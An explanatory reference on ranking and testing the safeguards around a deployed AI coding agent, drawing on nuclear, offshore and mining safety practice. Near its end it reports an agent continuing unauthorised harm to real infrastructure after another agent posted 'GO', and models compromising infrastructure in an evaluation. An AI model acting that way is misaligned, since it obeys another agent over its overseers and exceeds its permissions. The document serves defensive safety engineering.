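# Choosing and inspecting the principal safeguards around a deployed AI system

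## What a principal safeguard is and where the idea comes from

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or calling other services, as well as producing text. Companies that deploy agents put safeguards around them, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit harm from the system. An agent usually has several safeguards, and some matter more than others because losing them may leave nothing to stop a mistake from causing serious damage.

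UK regulators of nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms require operators to identify the equipment that safety mainly depends on, test it at set intervals and have competent people check it. The word "principal" comes from the nuclear sector. A principal safeguard is a main means of fulfilling an important safety function, so losing it would leave the function unfulfilled or seriously weakened. A supporting safeguard contributes to a safety function that does not mainly depend on it. Applying these industrial terms to AI is an analogy, and it doesn't imply that "principal" has a legal meaning in AI regulation.

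### A coding agent and its safeguards

Take an imaginary company that uses a coding agent. The agent reads and writes repositories (stores of source code and its history), runs the code it has written and can reach the network. An engineer asks it to fix a bug. It copies the repository, edits some files, downloads a software package it needs, runs the tests and proposes a change. The company has seven safeguards around it:

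- Access control: the rules and credentials that determine which data, tools and systems the agent may use. Its token opens four repositories and no customer database.
- A sandbox: an isolated computing environment that limits what code run by the agent can reach. It allows outgoing connections only to a few sites that distribute software packages.
- A monitor: a system that examines the agent's activity and raises an alert or blocks an action. Here a second AI model checks each command.
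- A content filter, which screens incoming requests and outgoing text, for instance for passwords or for malicious code.
- Trained behaviour: the developer of the underlying model has trained it to refuse some requests and to keep to its task.
- Human approval: an engineer must accept each change before it enters the live product.
- The means to stop it: staff on call can cancel the token and shut down every running copy.

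Without safeguards, the agent could leak the company's code and passwords, damage the live product, or attack somebody else's computers. Each of the seven measures addresses at least one of those harms, but the list alone doesn't show which measure would be the worst to lose.

### Defence in depth

Nuclear engineers assume that any single measure may fail, so they use defence in depth, which the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes as the provision of "multiple independent barriers to fault progression". *Categorisation of Safety Functions and Classification of Structures, Systems and Components* (2019), ONR's guide for its own inspectors, divides defence in depth into five levels. The right-hand column below is a rough translation of these levels to the coding agent and does not come from ONR.

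| Level | Objective at a nuclear site | Counterpart for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failure by design | Trained behaviour; a token with narrow rights |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Alerts from the monitor; an engineer's review |
| 3 | Control the faults that the designers planned for, so that they do not become accidents | The sandbox refuses a forbidden connection; the monitor blocks a command |
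| 4 | Control severe conditions that may go beyond those plans | Staff cancel all tokens and shut down every copy |
| 5 | Limit the consequences of a significant release | The company replaces leaked passwords and warns outsiders whom the leak affects |

The translation is loose, and ONR treats the means at each level as indicative rather than absolute. Some equipment also has roles at more than one level, such as the monitor in the table, which can both alert and block. In such cases, ONR wants the operator to name the separate functions and treat each appropriately.

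The first two levels mostly concern normal running, and the other three concern the response once something has gone wrong. ONR similarly distinguishes two kinds of equipment. Safety-related systems, such as a reactor's control rods, provide a safety benefit while doing ordinary work. Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, respond to faults. The agent's token is safety-related. The agent cannot work without it, so people will notice within minutes if it stops working. The shutdown control is a safety system and may sit unused for a year. If somebody renames the server it points to during that time, nobody will know until the day they need it. Engineers call this a latent failure, a fault that stays hidden until it is revealed by a test or a demand (an occasion on which a safeguard has to work).

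The guide's rule that earlier barriers should not rely on later ones is easy to break in software. A team that gives the agent a token for every repository, on the grounds that the monitor would catch any misuse, has weakened level 1 by relying on level 2 or 3. The number of safeguards may be unchanged, but in practice protection against misuse now depends entirely on the monitor.

ONR is more relaxed about level 5, which consists mainly of fire services, evacuation and sheltering. Much of this is outside the operator's control, and ONR sees less value in analysing or classifying it in detail. The measures must still exist and be ready for use.

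### Safety functions before devices

Before ranking any equipment, the operator has to write down what it is for. ONR defines a safety function as "a specific purpose or objective that must be accomplished in the interests of safety", and wants operators to describe it with as little reference as possible to the physical means. A reactor has three fundamental safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core and confining radioactive material. Analysts then break these down into narrower functions. For example, controlling the temperature of a spent fuel pond may require monitoring its temperature and level, detecting leaks, circulating coolant and transferring heat out of the pond. Analysts continue at least until each function clearly belongs to an identifiable system.

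For the coding agent, "keep source code and passwords inside the company" is a safety function, while "the sandbox blocks outgoing connections" describes a device. A team that starts from the device will confirm that the sandbox blocks connections and stop there. If it starts from the function instead, it will ask how code or passwords could get out, and will notice that even if the sandbox passes every test, the agent might publish a package containing the code through a site the sandbox allows, or write a password into a repository that outsiders can read.

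This is also why ONR expects operators to rank the functions first, without assuming a particular design. Relieving excess pressure, for example, is equally important whichever relief valves the designers choose and however many they use.

### Categories and classes

Operators sort functions into categories by how much they contribute to nuclear safety. They may use ONR's example scheme or another. In ONR's scheme, Category A covers "any function that plays a principal role in ensuring nuclear safety", Category B covers functions that make a significant contribution, and Category C covers any other function that contributes.

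The initial category depends on how bad the consequences would be if the function failed and how often the function is needed. Analysts plot the radiation dose that people would receive with no mitigation against that frequency, once for people on the site and once for people outside it, and use the higher of the two resulting categories. They put borderline cases in the more demanding category. A second, more qualitative step can then move the function up or down, for instance because of the long-term risks of cleaning up after an accident. An AI company has no radiation dose to plot, so it first needs another measure of how bad an unchecked failure would be.

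Equipment goes into classes. ONR speaks of "structures, systems and components", or SSCs, and the wording of its three classes is where the idea of a principal safeguard comes from. Class 1 is "any SSC that forms a principal means of fulfilling Category A safety function". Class 2 takes in an SSC that "makes a significant contribution to fulfilling a Category A safety function", and also one that is a principal means for a Category B function. Class 3 is "any other SSC contributing to a categorised safety function". The initial class follows from a small grid:

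| | Principal means | Significant means | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A function | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| Category B function | Class 2 | Class 3 | |
| Category C function | Class 3 | | |

If the company puts "keep source code and passwords inside" in Category A and relies on the sandbox as the principal means, the sandbox is Class 1. The content filter that looks for passwords in outgoing text might be a significant means, which would make it Class 2. It would stay in Class 2 even if it also served a less important function, because equipment with several functions is classed by the one in the highest category.

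ONR requires an operator with two means of fulfilling a function to name one of them as principal, since calling both "significant" would keep both out of the higher class. The operator also may not normally replace one Class 1 system with two Class 2 systems. If there is no reasonable alternative, the operator has to show that the combination achieves the integrity of the system it replaces. Software developers are tempted to make a similar substitution because three simple filters are easier to build than one good sandbox.

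Redundancy means having more than one safeguard that can fulfil the same safety function. Diversity is redundancy using safeguards that differ in design, supplier or principle. Engineers want diversity because of common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail. ONR sets no general number of safety systems per function, and one Class 1 system may be enough in some circumstances. But it expects at least two diverse systems for shutting down a civil reactor. It also expects any Class 1 system to keep working despite any single random failure inside it, except in exceptional circumstances.

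Each class also carries an expected reliability. For equipment that acts on demand, ONR gives the probability that it fails when needed:

- Class 1: between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000
- Class 2: between one in 100 and one in 1,000
- Class 3: between one in 10 and one in 100

For equipment that runs continuously, the same figures apply as failures per year. A monitor that missed one dangerous command in twenty would fall in the Class 3 range. The comparison is crude because an agent, unlike a stuck valve, may try the same thing many times in different ways. But it shows roughly how far a useful monitor can fall short of what a nuclear inspector would expect of a principal means.

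ONR wants prevention to take priority, and its scheme initially treats equipment that prevents faults during normal running as a principal means. Yet ONR concedes that control systems for normal operation are often too complex for a high class to be practicable. The highest class then goes to the protective systems, which respond when something goes wrong. This may be the part of the scheme that matters most for AI, because a large language model is a very complex system for normal operation. By the same reasoning, a company that could not demonstrate to a high standard that its model behaves well would have to put its most demanding requirements on the measures around the model.

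### The 2026 draft

ONR is revising the Safety Assessment Principles on which the guide is based. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the consultation ran from 27 July to 18 September 2026, with the final version due in December. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), keeps the three categories, the three classes and the phrase "principal means", but it applies the classes to "safety measures" instead of structures, systems and components. A safety measure is anything that delivers a safety function or contributes to delivering it, including human actions.

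This change is smaller than it looks, because the 2019 guide already expected operators to classify human actions by an equivalent method. The consultation document (ONR, 2026) does not list classification among the main changes. The new wording still suits an AI company better, since an engineer's approval is not a piece of equipment and it would be odd to call trained behaviour a component.

The draft also makes two points that are relevant to software. A failure in a lower-class measure should not spread to a higher-class one, and whatever prevents the spread belongs in the higher class. A supporting service has the same class as the measure it supports, unless the measure can do its job without it. For example, if a Class 1 monitor needs a log to work, the log is Class 1 too.

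### What classification brings with it

A class indicates how much confidence the operator needs in a piece of equipment, and it governs how people design, build, maintain, test and inspect it. Under ONR's draft, Class 1 and 2 measures should follow nuclear-specific, national or international codes, and the operator has to justify any non-nuclear code. Class 3 measures may use an ordinary industrial standard if no nuclear one exists. If there is no established code, the operator should adapt an approach used for similar equipment of comparable importance, or show by experience, tests or analysis that the measure works. The last option is probably the most relevant to a monitor built on a language model.

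Condition 28 of the site licence, set out in ONR's *LC 28*, requires the operator to make arrangements for regular and systematic examination, inspection, maintenance and testing of all plant that may affect safety. Each plant must have a maintenance schedule. Suitably qualified and experienced people must do the work within the scheduled intervals, following written schemes and supervised by a qualified person whom the operator has appointed. If anyone supervising a test finds a sign that safety may be affected, they must tell the operator "forthwith", and the operator must act, investigate, and record and report the matter.

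Missing a test interval is itself a breach unless ONR has agreed to an extension. Operators may leave less important items off the schedule if they justify it, though those items still need adequate testing. The written procedures should have clear pass and fail criteria. After the work, the operator has to prove that the equipment functions before putting it back into service.

That last requirement, like the close control over maintenance in general, exists because maintenance on one system can unintentionally disable another. ONR reports such cases and gives the example of a worker isolating an electrical board that also powers the intruder alarm at the site's perimeter. In software, an administrator might pause a logging service for an upgrade and leave the monitor with nothing to examine.

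For the coding agent, such a schedule would contain proof tests, which are planned tests meant to reveal latent failures in a safeguard. For example, a script might try to open a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox. The test would pass only if the sandbox refused the connection and the attempt appeared in the log. A proof test's test coverage is the share of possible latent failures it would reveal. This script has low coverage because it tries only one of many routes.

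Safeguards also need testing between scheduled dates. In its draft principles, ONR anticipates proof tests both periodically and after modifications and repairs. It also wants a new inspection or validation after any event that might have challenged a system's reliability. The equivalent for AI is a change trigger, which is an event, such as a new model or an altered configuration, that requires a test before the next scheduled one.

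### The offshore rule

Offshore oil and gas adopted a similar idea after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988. Responsibility for offshore safety then passed from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace safety regulator. In *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide*, Richardson and Bowker trace the "safety critical element" to 1992 regulations that followed the accident. Both worked for Atkins, a consultancy that writes safety documents for operators.

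The current definition is in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, where the term is now "safety and environmental-critical elements". These are parts of an installation and its plant, expressly including computer programmes, whose failure "could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident", or which have "a purpose" of preventing such an accident or limiting its effect. A major accident includes a fire, explosion or loss of well control that causes, or has significant potential to cause, death or serious injury.

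This definition is broader than ONR's Class 1, and it does not rank the elements it covers. If "major accident" were redefined to suit the coding agent, the purpose condition would probably cover all seven safeguards, including the weak ones. The failure condition would also cover things that are not safeguards, such as the store where the company keeps its master passwords. The offshore definition is therefore good for making sure that nothing important is missing from the list, but it does not help the company decide where to put its best engineers, which is the purpose of the nuclear notion of a principal means.

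HSE's *Verification* states that critical elements must be suitable at the start and remain suitable for the life of the installation. The operator also needs assurance of this from an independent inspector, a competent person or body that did not design the safeguard, does not run it and has no stake in whether it passes.

"Suitable" means little until somebody has written down what the element must do. Offshore operators do this in a performance standard, and Richardson and Bowker describe a common format with five headings. For the agent's monitor, these would roughly cover which actions it must catch (functionality), the share of the time it must be ready (availability), how likely it is to work when needed (reliability), whether it keeps working once an accident is under way, for example after the agent has escaped its sandbox (survivability), and which other safeguards it depends on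 (interaction).

Richardson and Bowker also found operators who had written such a standard when designing the equipment and then used it unchanged in daily operation, in at least one case for several years. Design and operation need different standards. For a fire pump, the design standard sets the flow and pressure it must deliver, and the operating standard sets how staff make sure it still delivers them. A company that evaluated its monitor only once, before launch, has a design standard but no operating standard.

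## How to decide which safeguards are principal

ONR's grid gives equipment a class once the operator has decided which equipment is the principal means of fulfilling a function. That decision takes separate work. Engineers in the nuclear, chemical and mining industries go about it in similar ways, and their methods combine into five steps:

1. Name the harm.
2. State the safety functions that would prevent or limit it.
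3. Map each safeguard to the functions it serves.
4. Remove one safeguard at a time, on paper, and ask whether the function survives.
5. Check whether the safeguards that remained in step 4 deserve the credit they got there.

The last two steps belong together, since a function survives the loss of one safeguard only if the others really work.

### Harm, functions and safeguards

ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, starts the analysis from the "unprotected plant". Analysts work out how often each fault would occur and how bad it would be if there were no safety systems. The only protection they may count is from things like thick shielding, which is certain to be there and works simply by being there. For the coding agent, the equivalent is to assume that it obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a software package and that nothing stops it. Its trained refusals don't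 count yet, because they are among the safeguards under examination.

Analysts can easily make this starting risk look smaller than it is. ONR warns against "salami slicing", which means dividing one common fault into many rare ones until each looks negligible. A software team would be doing this if it listed forty routes by which a password might leak and dismissed each as improbable. ONR also warns against treating a protective feature as a background condition. Its example is a worker who enters a radioactive cell after a monitor has failed to detect the radiation. The monitor acts because someone is about to enter, so its failure counts as the failure of a safety system. In doubtful cases, ONR prefers analysts to call the feature a safety system, because they then have to examine what it shares with the others.

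A company also has to decide which harms justify this much work. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an industry body, recommends judging them by the worst foreseeable loss, since people often misjudge the likelihood of rare disasters (*Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide*, 2015). This advice suits AI well because a company can estimate what it would cost to lose its customer database but has little idea how often an agent will try to send it somewhere.

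ICMM uses a bowtie diagram for the mapping step. The unwanted event sits in the middle, with its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and every control must sit on a line between them. ICMM counts something as a control only if it is a human act, an object or a system, it prevents or mitigates the event, and people can specify, observe, measure and audit its performance. Management plans, risk assessments, staff training, supervision and maintenance matter, but they don't qualify because none of them stops an event. By the same reasoning, an AI company would not count its usage policy or its published safety commitments as controls.

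Whether an item is itself a safeguard also depends on how it is used. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) consider how AI fits into the safety barriers of their employer, the Norwegian oil company Equinor. An AI application that shuts down equipment is part of a barrier. One that helps an operator interpret many alarms at once only improves the performance of the operator, who remains part of the barrier. Similarly, the coding agent's monitor is a safeguard if it blocks commands, but if it only writes summaries, the safeguard is the engineer who reads them.

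### The removal test

For each function, the analyst imagines removing one safeguard and leaving everything else in place, and asks whether the function would still be performed. ICMM uses this test to define a critical control as one whose absence or failure "would significantly increase the risk despite the existence of the other controls".

A safeguard is principal for a particular function, and a team that ranks its safeguards in one general list will lose this information. One such function is "keep source code and passwords inside the company". It would largely survive without an engineer's approval of the agent's changes, because approval governs what enters the live product and comes after the agent has run its code. Without the sandbox, that code could send any file it can read to any address. The content filter would not help much, since it screens the agent's text and not the network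 traffic of a program the agent starts. So the sandbox is principal for this function. For "no harmful change enters the live product", the result is roughly the reverse, and the engineer's approval matters most.

ONR also imagines removing something, but to decide whether it is a safety system at all. It gives the example of the net under a tightrope walker, whose walk would go on as before without it. Used together, the two tests pick out the safeguards whose latent failures matter most, which are those that nobody would miss in normal work but that the function cannot do without. The sandbox's network block is one of these, because an agent will carry on fixing bugs after the block has stopped working.

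The removal test can mislead when safeguards overlap. Suppose the company blocks forbidden connections both in the sandbox and at the edge of its network. Removing either block leaves the function intact, so a careless analyst would call both supporting, even though losing both would be a disaster. ONR's rule avoids this mistake by requiring the operator to name one of two means as principal. A team can also apply the test to the pair together.

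### Which safeguards deserve credit

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis to decide how much to rely on each safeguard. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then reduce that figure for each safeguard they accept as an independent protection layer. The size of the reduction is called the layer's credit. For instance, a layer that fails one in every ten times it is needed reduces the figure by a factor of ten. To qualify, a layer should be specific, independent, dependable and auditable.

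A specific layer exists to prevent or limit one identifiable event. ONR very strongly prefers single-purpose safety systems, because faults in extra functions can interfere with the safety function. According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), software can enforce some policies on a language model's output exactly, but no algorithm can do so for others. In those cases, a guardrail that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permissible outputs. This is also a reason to give credit more readily to a specific rule like "no connections except to these five addresses" than to a broad one like "no harmful output", although it doesn't show how often a real filter makes mistakes.

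An independent layer works no matter what caused the problem and whether or not other layers have failed. A monitor that reads a log the agent can edit is not independent of the agent.

Judging a layer dependable requires evidence that it will work when needed, including evidence about faults in its design. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes neural guardrails, which learn from examples, from symbolic ones, which enforce explicit rules, as access control does. The paper presents symbolic guardrails as a practical way to get guarantees. But each symbolic guardrail enforces only one class of requirement, and even perfect enforcement gives no protection against an action that no rule covers.

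A layer is auditable if people can test it and records show the results. ICMM says companies must not treat the absence of accidents as evidence that controls work. When several controls overlap, one can fail without an accident because another catches the problem.

### A worked case: overfilling a fuel tank

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, applies this analysis to petrol tanks. The harm is that a tank overflows, the vapour explodes and people die. The safety function is to keep the petrol in the tank.

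In normal running, an operator watches a gauge and stops the transfer at the right level. The operator can also set a "stop gauge", an alarm that warns when the transfer is nearing its planned end. Suppose the tank has two more safeguards: a high-level alarm with its own sensor, and an automatic cut-off with its own sensor and valve. A wall around the tank may also catch spilt petrol, but the mapping step sets the wall aside here because it has a different function, which is to limit the consequences of a spill.

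The stop gauge does not qualify as a protection layer because it relies on the same operator who has to stop the transfer, and companies do not design or manage it to the standard for safety instruments. The report therefore counts it as part of the ordinary control system, where it may make the operator somewhat more reliable. That benefit is uncertain because some operators come to depend on the gauge's reminder to know when to act.

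Whether the high-level alarm passes depends on what went wrong. If the tank's gauge has failed, the operator may still be alert, and an alarm with its own sensor gives them a second chance to stop the transfer. If the operator has failed to stop the transfer, they may miss the alarm too, and analysts may have to give it no credit. Even when the alarm earns credit, the report caps that credit at a factor of ten if the alarm shares parts with the ordinary control system, and the operator counts as one of those parts. ONR similarly assigns an alarm inside the plant's expected range to the control system and an alarm beyond that range to a safety system.

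The following example shows how removal and credit work together. Under the report, a company cannot claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years. The example uses that rate for the gauge. Its other assumptions are made up for illustration: the tank is always filling, every overflow kills between two and ten people, the operator misses the high-level alarm one time in ten, and the cut-off fails one time in a thousand.

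| Safeguard removed | Yearly chance of an overflow |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 114,000 |
| Stop gauge | About 1 in 114,000 |
| High-level alarm | About 1 in 11,400 |
| Automatic cut-off | About 1 in 114 |

For an accident with two to ten deaths, the report treats a yearly chance between one in 10,000 and one in a million as tolerable if the company has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The risk of the tank overflowing stays within that range without the alarm, but without the cut-off the tank overflows nearly ninety times as often as the upper limit allows. So the cut-off is the principal safeguard, the alarm is a supporting one, and the stop gauge gets no credit beyond what the company has already claimed for its operator. Multiplying the figures like this is valid only if the gauge, the alarm and the cut-off share no weakness.

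The result also depends on whether the analysts have thought of every cause. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined such studies by operators of fuel storage sites and found incomplete lists of causes, so the operators may have underestimated how often their protection layers would have to act. An AI company should expect to do worse, at least at first, because, unlike accidental overfills, attacks on an agent come from people who look for routes that the company has not listed.

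### The mining industry's version

ICMM calls its approach critical control management, and a critical control is close to what this reference calls a principal safeguard. To select one, ICMM suggests four questions:

- Is the control crucial to preventing the event or minimising its consequences?
- Is it the only control, or would another back it up if it failed?
- Would its absence or failure significantly increase the risk despite the other controls?
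- Does it address several causes, or mitigate several consequences?

A decision tree from the mining company BHP Billiton, which ICMM reprints, also includes the question of whether the control is independent.

The question about several causes helps identify safeguards that layer of protection analysis can miss. Chemical engineers using this method study one scenario at a time, so a safeguard that helps a little in twenty scenarios may not stand out in any of them. ICMM normally classifies such a control as critical. For the coding agent, the obvious candidate is access control, because a token with narrow rights reduces what the agent can leak, damage or use to attack others.

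Mining companies mostly decide how crucial a control is by discussing it, without measured failure rates. This is less exact than the analysis of the fuel tank, but most AI companies would have to do the same, since few of them know how often their safeguards fail. To partly compensate, ICMM says every critical control must have a performance requirement, a named owner and a trigger for action. In its example, a sealed and pressurised cab protects drivers from diesel exhaust, and the air filter must be more than 99 per cent efficient. If 5 per cent of inspections and tests find ventilation problems that nobody fixes before the truck returns to service, the company has to shut down, review the control or investigate.

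A control can also lose its critical status if it performs badly. ICMM wants companies to end up with a "critical few" and thinks long lists draw attention away from the controls that matter. Nkomfe (2026) reports in *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety* that a new edition of the guide, published in April 2026, has stronger criteria for identifying and verifying critical controls.

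### Services that safeguards depend on

A principal safeguard usually depends on other systems. ONR's definition of a safety system includes everything that detects the fault, decides what to do and acts, along with any supporting service whose failure could impair the safety function, including maintenance, testing and calibration. ICMM does not class maintenance as a control, which is compatible with ONR's definition because maintenance does not itself stop an accident. The maintenance of a principal safeguard still deserves as much care as the safeguard itself.

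For an AI agent, the most important services of this kind are identity systems and logs. They take the rank of whatever they support, as in ONR's draft principles, unless they fail safe, meaning that their failure leaves the system in a safe state. A service can fail safe for one safeguard but not for another. Suppose one identity system issues the agent's tokens and checks the on-call engineers' passwords. If it breaks down, the agent gets no new tokens, which is safe for access control. But the engineers cannot log in to use the stop control, which is dangerous because copies of the agent are still running. The identity system therefore takes the stop control's rank.

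The monitor's log fails safe if the monitor blocks every command it cannot log, because a broken log will then halt the agent and somebody will come to fix it.

Teams often don't know about these dependencies until they look. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, advice on equipment that captures fuel vapour, tells operators to examine the ordinary control system to find out which safety functions depend on it, and to compare what they find on site with the drawings. For software, this would mean tracing the live configuration instead of relying on the architecture diagram.

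### How far AI developers argue for their choice

Developers of the most advanced models publish frontier safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each company on each criterion, and with each score they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

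Their benchmark includes an argument much like steps 4 and 5. A company should say what level of risk it will accept, then define measurable thresholds for how dangerous a model is and for how well the safeguards must work at that level of danger. It should also explain why meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the remaining risk acceptable. These safeguards include deployment measures such as input and output filters and usage monitoring.

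Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median was 21 per cent on risk treatment, which covers safeguards and the evidence for them. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion there would have scored 54 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without that definition, nobody can tell whether a safety function has "survived" the loss of a safeguard. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, and outsiders cannot run the removal test on unspecified safeguards.

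These scores are limited because Stelling and colleagues scored only whether a framework contains a commitment, without judging how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. They acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the assessors. A company may also have a better argument in its internal files than in its public framework. Still, the result fits a wider review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which found that established safety engineering has been applied comparatively little to frontier AI, and that some emerging practices may even undermine it.

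AI companies often call their safeguards "guardrails", but the word doesn't help in deciding which ones are principal. A roadside guardrail is a fixed piece of steel with a known strength and one job, whereas an AI "guardrail" may be a filter, a rule about access or a second model. The word doesn't show which function the safeguard serves or what would be left if it failed. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces a paper on the concept, suggests that this picture may be too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways of controlling risk. The word also implies something fixed, while the April 2026 version of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes guardrails that have to keep up with changing models, uses and attackers, and that otherwise risk letting harmful behaviour through or blocking legitimate work.

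### What a short list can miss

Calling some safeguards principal may encourage people to neglect the rest. ONR addresses this by requiring adequate testing even for items left off the maintenance schedule. The fuel tank example shows why this matters, since overflows would become ten times as frequent whether the gauge failed ten times as often or the cut-off became ten times less reliable. The principal safeguard is the one whose complete loss does the most harm, but the others still need maintenance. ONR's rule works only if somebody pays for the lesser tests, and a team short of time will be tempted to skip them.

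Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a more fundamental objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She argues that many accidents in complex systems arise from how the components interact, even though each one does what its designers specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely explanation was that the software mistook a brief signal from the unfolding landing legs for a touchdown and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers knew the legs might produce such a signal. A list of barriers with a failure rate for each would not have revealed this problem.

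An agent can fail in a similar way. Suppose it is moving customer files between two stores and has temporarily opened a folder to the internet so the transfer can run. Staff notice something odd and stop the agent halfway. The stop control works, and the transfer script ends with the correct command to close the folder, but the agent never reaches that command, so the files stay exposed.

Leveson is right about the removal test. It changes one part and holds everything else fixed, so it can rank safeguards against accidents that analysts have already imagined, but it will not find new ones. Starting from safety functions helps a little, because a team can see that "keep customer files private" has failed even though every device passed its test. Leveson's own method goes further by having analysts list the commands by which people and software control a process, then ask how each could be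 dangerous if it were missing, unwanted, badly timed or cut short. The list would include "stop the agent", and asking about its timing should reveal cases like the half-finished transfer. A company would do best to do this analysis before step 1 and then apply the removal test to the accidents it finds.

Ringstad and colleagues try to combine the two ways of thinking. They keep the barriers but add the human and organisational factors around them, such as operators who rely too heavily on an AI system or don't know which tasks are still theirs. They also criticise assessments that test an AI model outside the setting where people will use it. Their framework is still an outline, and they say practical tools for applying it don't exist yet.

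## Access control and sandboxing

The sandbox and access control are the most likely principal safeguards for the coding agent so far. Both consist of smaller components, and someone can misconfigure any one while the rest look fine.

### One action from request to effect

Suppose the coding agent tries to install a software package. The language model only produces text containing a command, and an ordinary program around the model, often called a harness, passes the command on. The company can configure all the software between that text and the installed package.

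When the run starts, the harness registers it with the identity system, which gives the agent an identity separate from the engineer's. Other components can then assign rights to that identity and record the agent's actions under it. If the agent runs under the engineer's account instead, it can open everything the engineer can, perhaps including the customer database, and nobody can tell from the logs which of the two acted. Customers of commercial products face the same choice. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the data an agent can reach depends partly on how it authenticates, and in some runs it can use the connection of the person it is working for.

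The identity system also issues a credential, in this case a token, which is a string of characters that the agent presents to other services to prove its identity. A short-lived credential expires soon after the task should be finished, say after an hour, and services then refuse it. If somebody forgets to set the expiry, anyone who finds a copy in a log file next year could still use it to open the same four repositories.

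Before the command goes further, a policy engine checks it against written rules about what this agent may do. *The Problem with Trusting the Model*, by Oracle's A-Team, describes a check in which the identity system establishes who is acting, the policy engine returns a predictable yes or no, and the agent never approves its own action. A typical mistake in the rules is to write an asterisk instead of a repository's name, which gives the agent access to every repository.

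The command then runs in a container, which is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the restriction by hiding other files and blocking certain operations. This matters because installing a package often runs code written by strangers. An engineer who connects a folder on the host machine to the container for convenience may expose any passwords in that folder.

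Containers on the same machine share one kernel, so a flaw in it can expose all of them. The company therefore puts the container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates the virtual machine from the physical one, so code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel controls only that virtual machine. Much of this benefit is lost if several runs share one virtual machine, or if the virtual machine holds a credential for administering the company's cloud account.

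Finally, the download request reaches a firewall outside the virtual machine, where code running inside should have no way to change the rules. The firewall compares the destination with a list of approved sites. If the list is too broad, the code can send files to sites that should be blocked. Approving a site that accepts uploads or fetches any other address on request is a harder mistake to notice, because the firewall detects only a permitted connection.

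OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise advises companies that run agents to use isolated computing such as virtual machines, keep separate environments for work that must not share data, and allow outbound traffic only to approved destinations.

### Least privilege and denial by default

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the rights that its task requires. The coding agent's token gives access to four repositories, but fixing one bug probably requires only one of them. Short-lived credentials follow the same principle by limiting how long the rights last.

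Permissions are often too broad because they cover a kind of data rather than a particular action. *Why AI agents need their own permission model*, by Auth0, a company that sells identity software, gives the example of a customer support agent with permission to write to the billing system. If a user asks for a $10,000 refund, the access rules don't distinguish it from a $10 refund. A narrower permission would allow refunds only up to $50.

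Denial by default means refusing anything that no rule allows. If the company forgets to allow a site that the agent needs, the agent fails and an engineer complains, whereas a site that the company forgot to block would stay open unnoticed. Denial by default also applies when the check itself breaks down. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a service at OpenAI that authorises research jobs. If the service is unavailable, the software that runs the models refuses every request. OpenAI put the check in that software because it has a few uniform code paths, whereas researchers frequently change the code of individual jobs and might leave the check out.

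Narrow rules get in the way of legitimate work, so people keep widening them. They also do little to limit what an agent uses its permissions for. In a guide to agent security for businesses, OpenAI imagines an invoice agent that renews a software subscription to keep processing invoices. The rules may permit the supplier and the amount, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a contract.

*The Agent Access Model*, by the network security vendor Cloudflare, proposes checking each action against the agent's identity, its task and the sensitive resources it has already touched during the run. Touching a sensitive resource can only reduce what the agent may do next. The coding agent might lose its right to open new connections after reading a file of passwords, for example. This would help prevent leaks, but somebody still has to define the task precisely enough for a program to check it.

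### Why the rules belong outside the model

"Connections only to these five sites" is a complete rule, and an engineer can test it by trying a sixth. The result should hold as long as the configuration and software stay the same. A model's restraint can't be specified as completely, and it varies with the circumstances. OpenAI measured how often its models compromised infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and harness that ChatGPT users get. Restraint can evidently be an effective safeguard, but a test in one setting is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

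An agent's judgement can change within a single run. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent reasons that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and pauses, but continues after another agent posts "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Messages between agents do not change a firewall's rules. OpenVPN's *Your AI Agent Should Get Less Network Access Than Your Intern* reports that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, advises companies to enforce authorisation in the systems that receive an agent's requests rather than leave the decision to the model.

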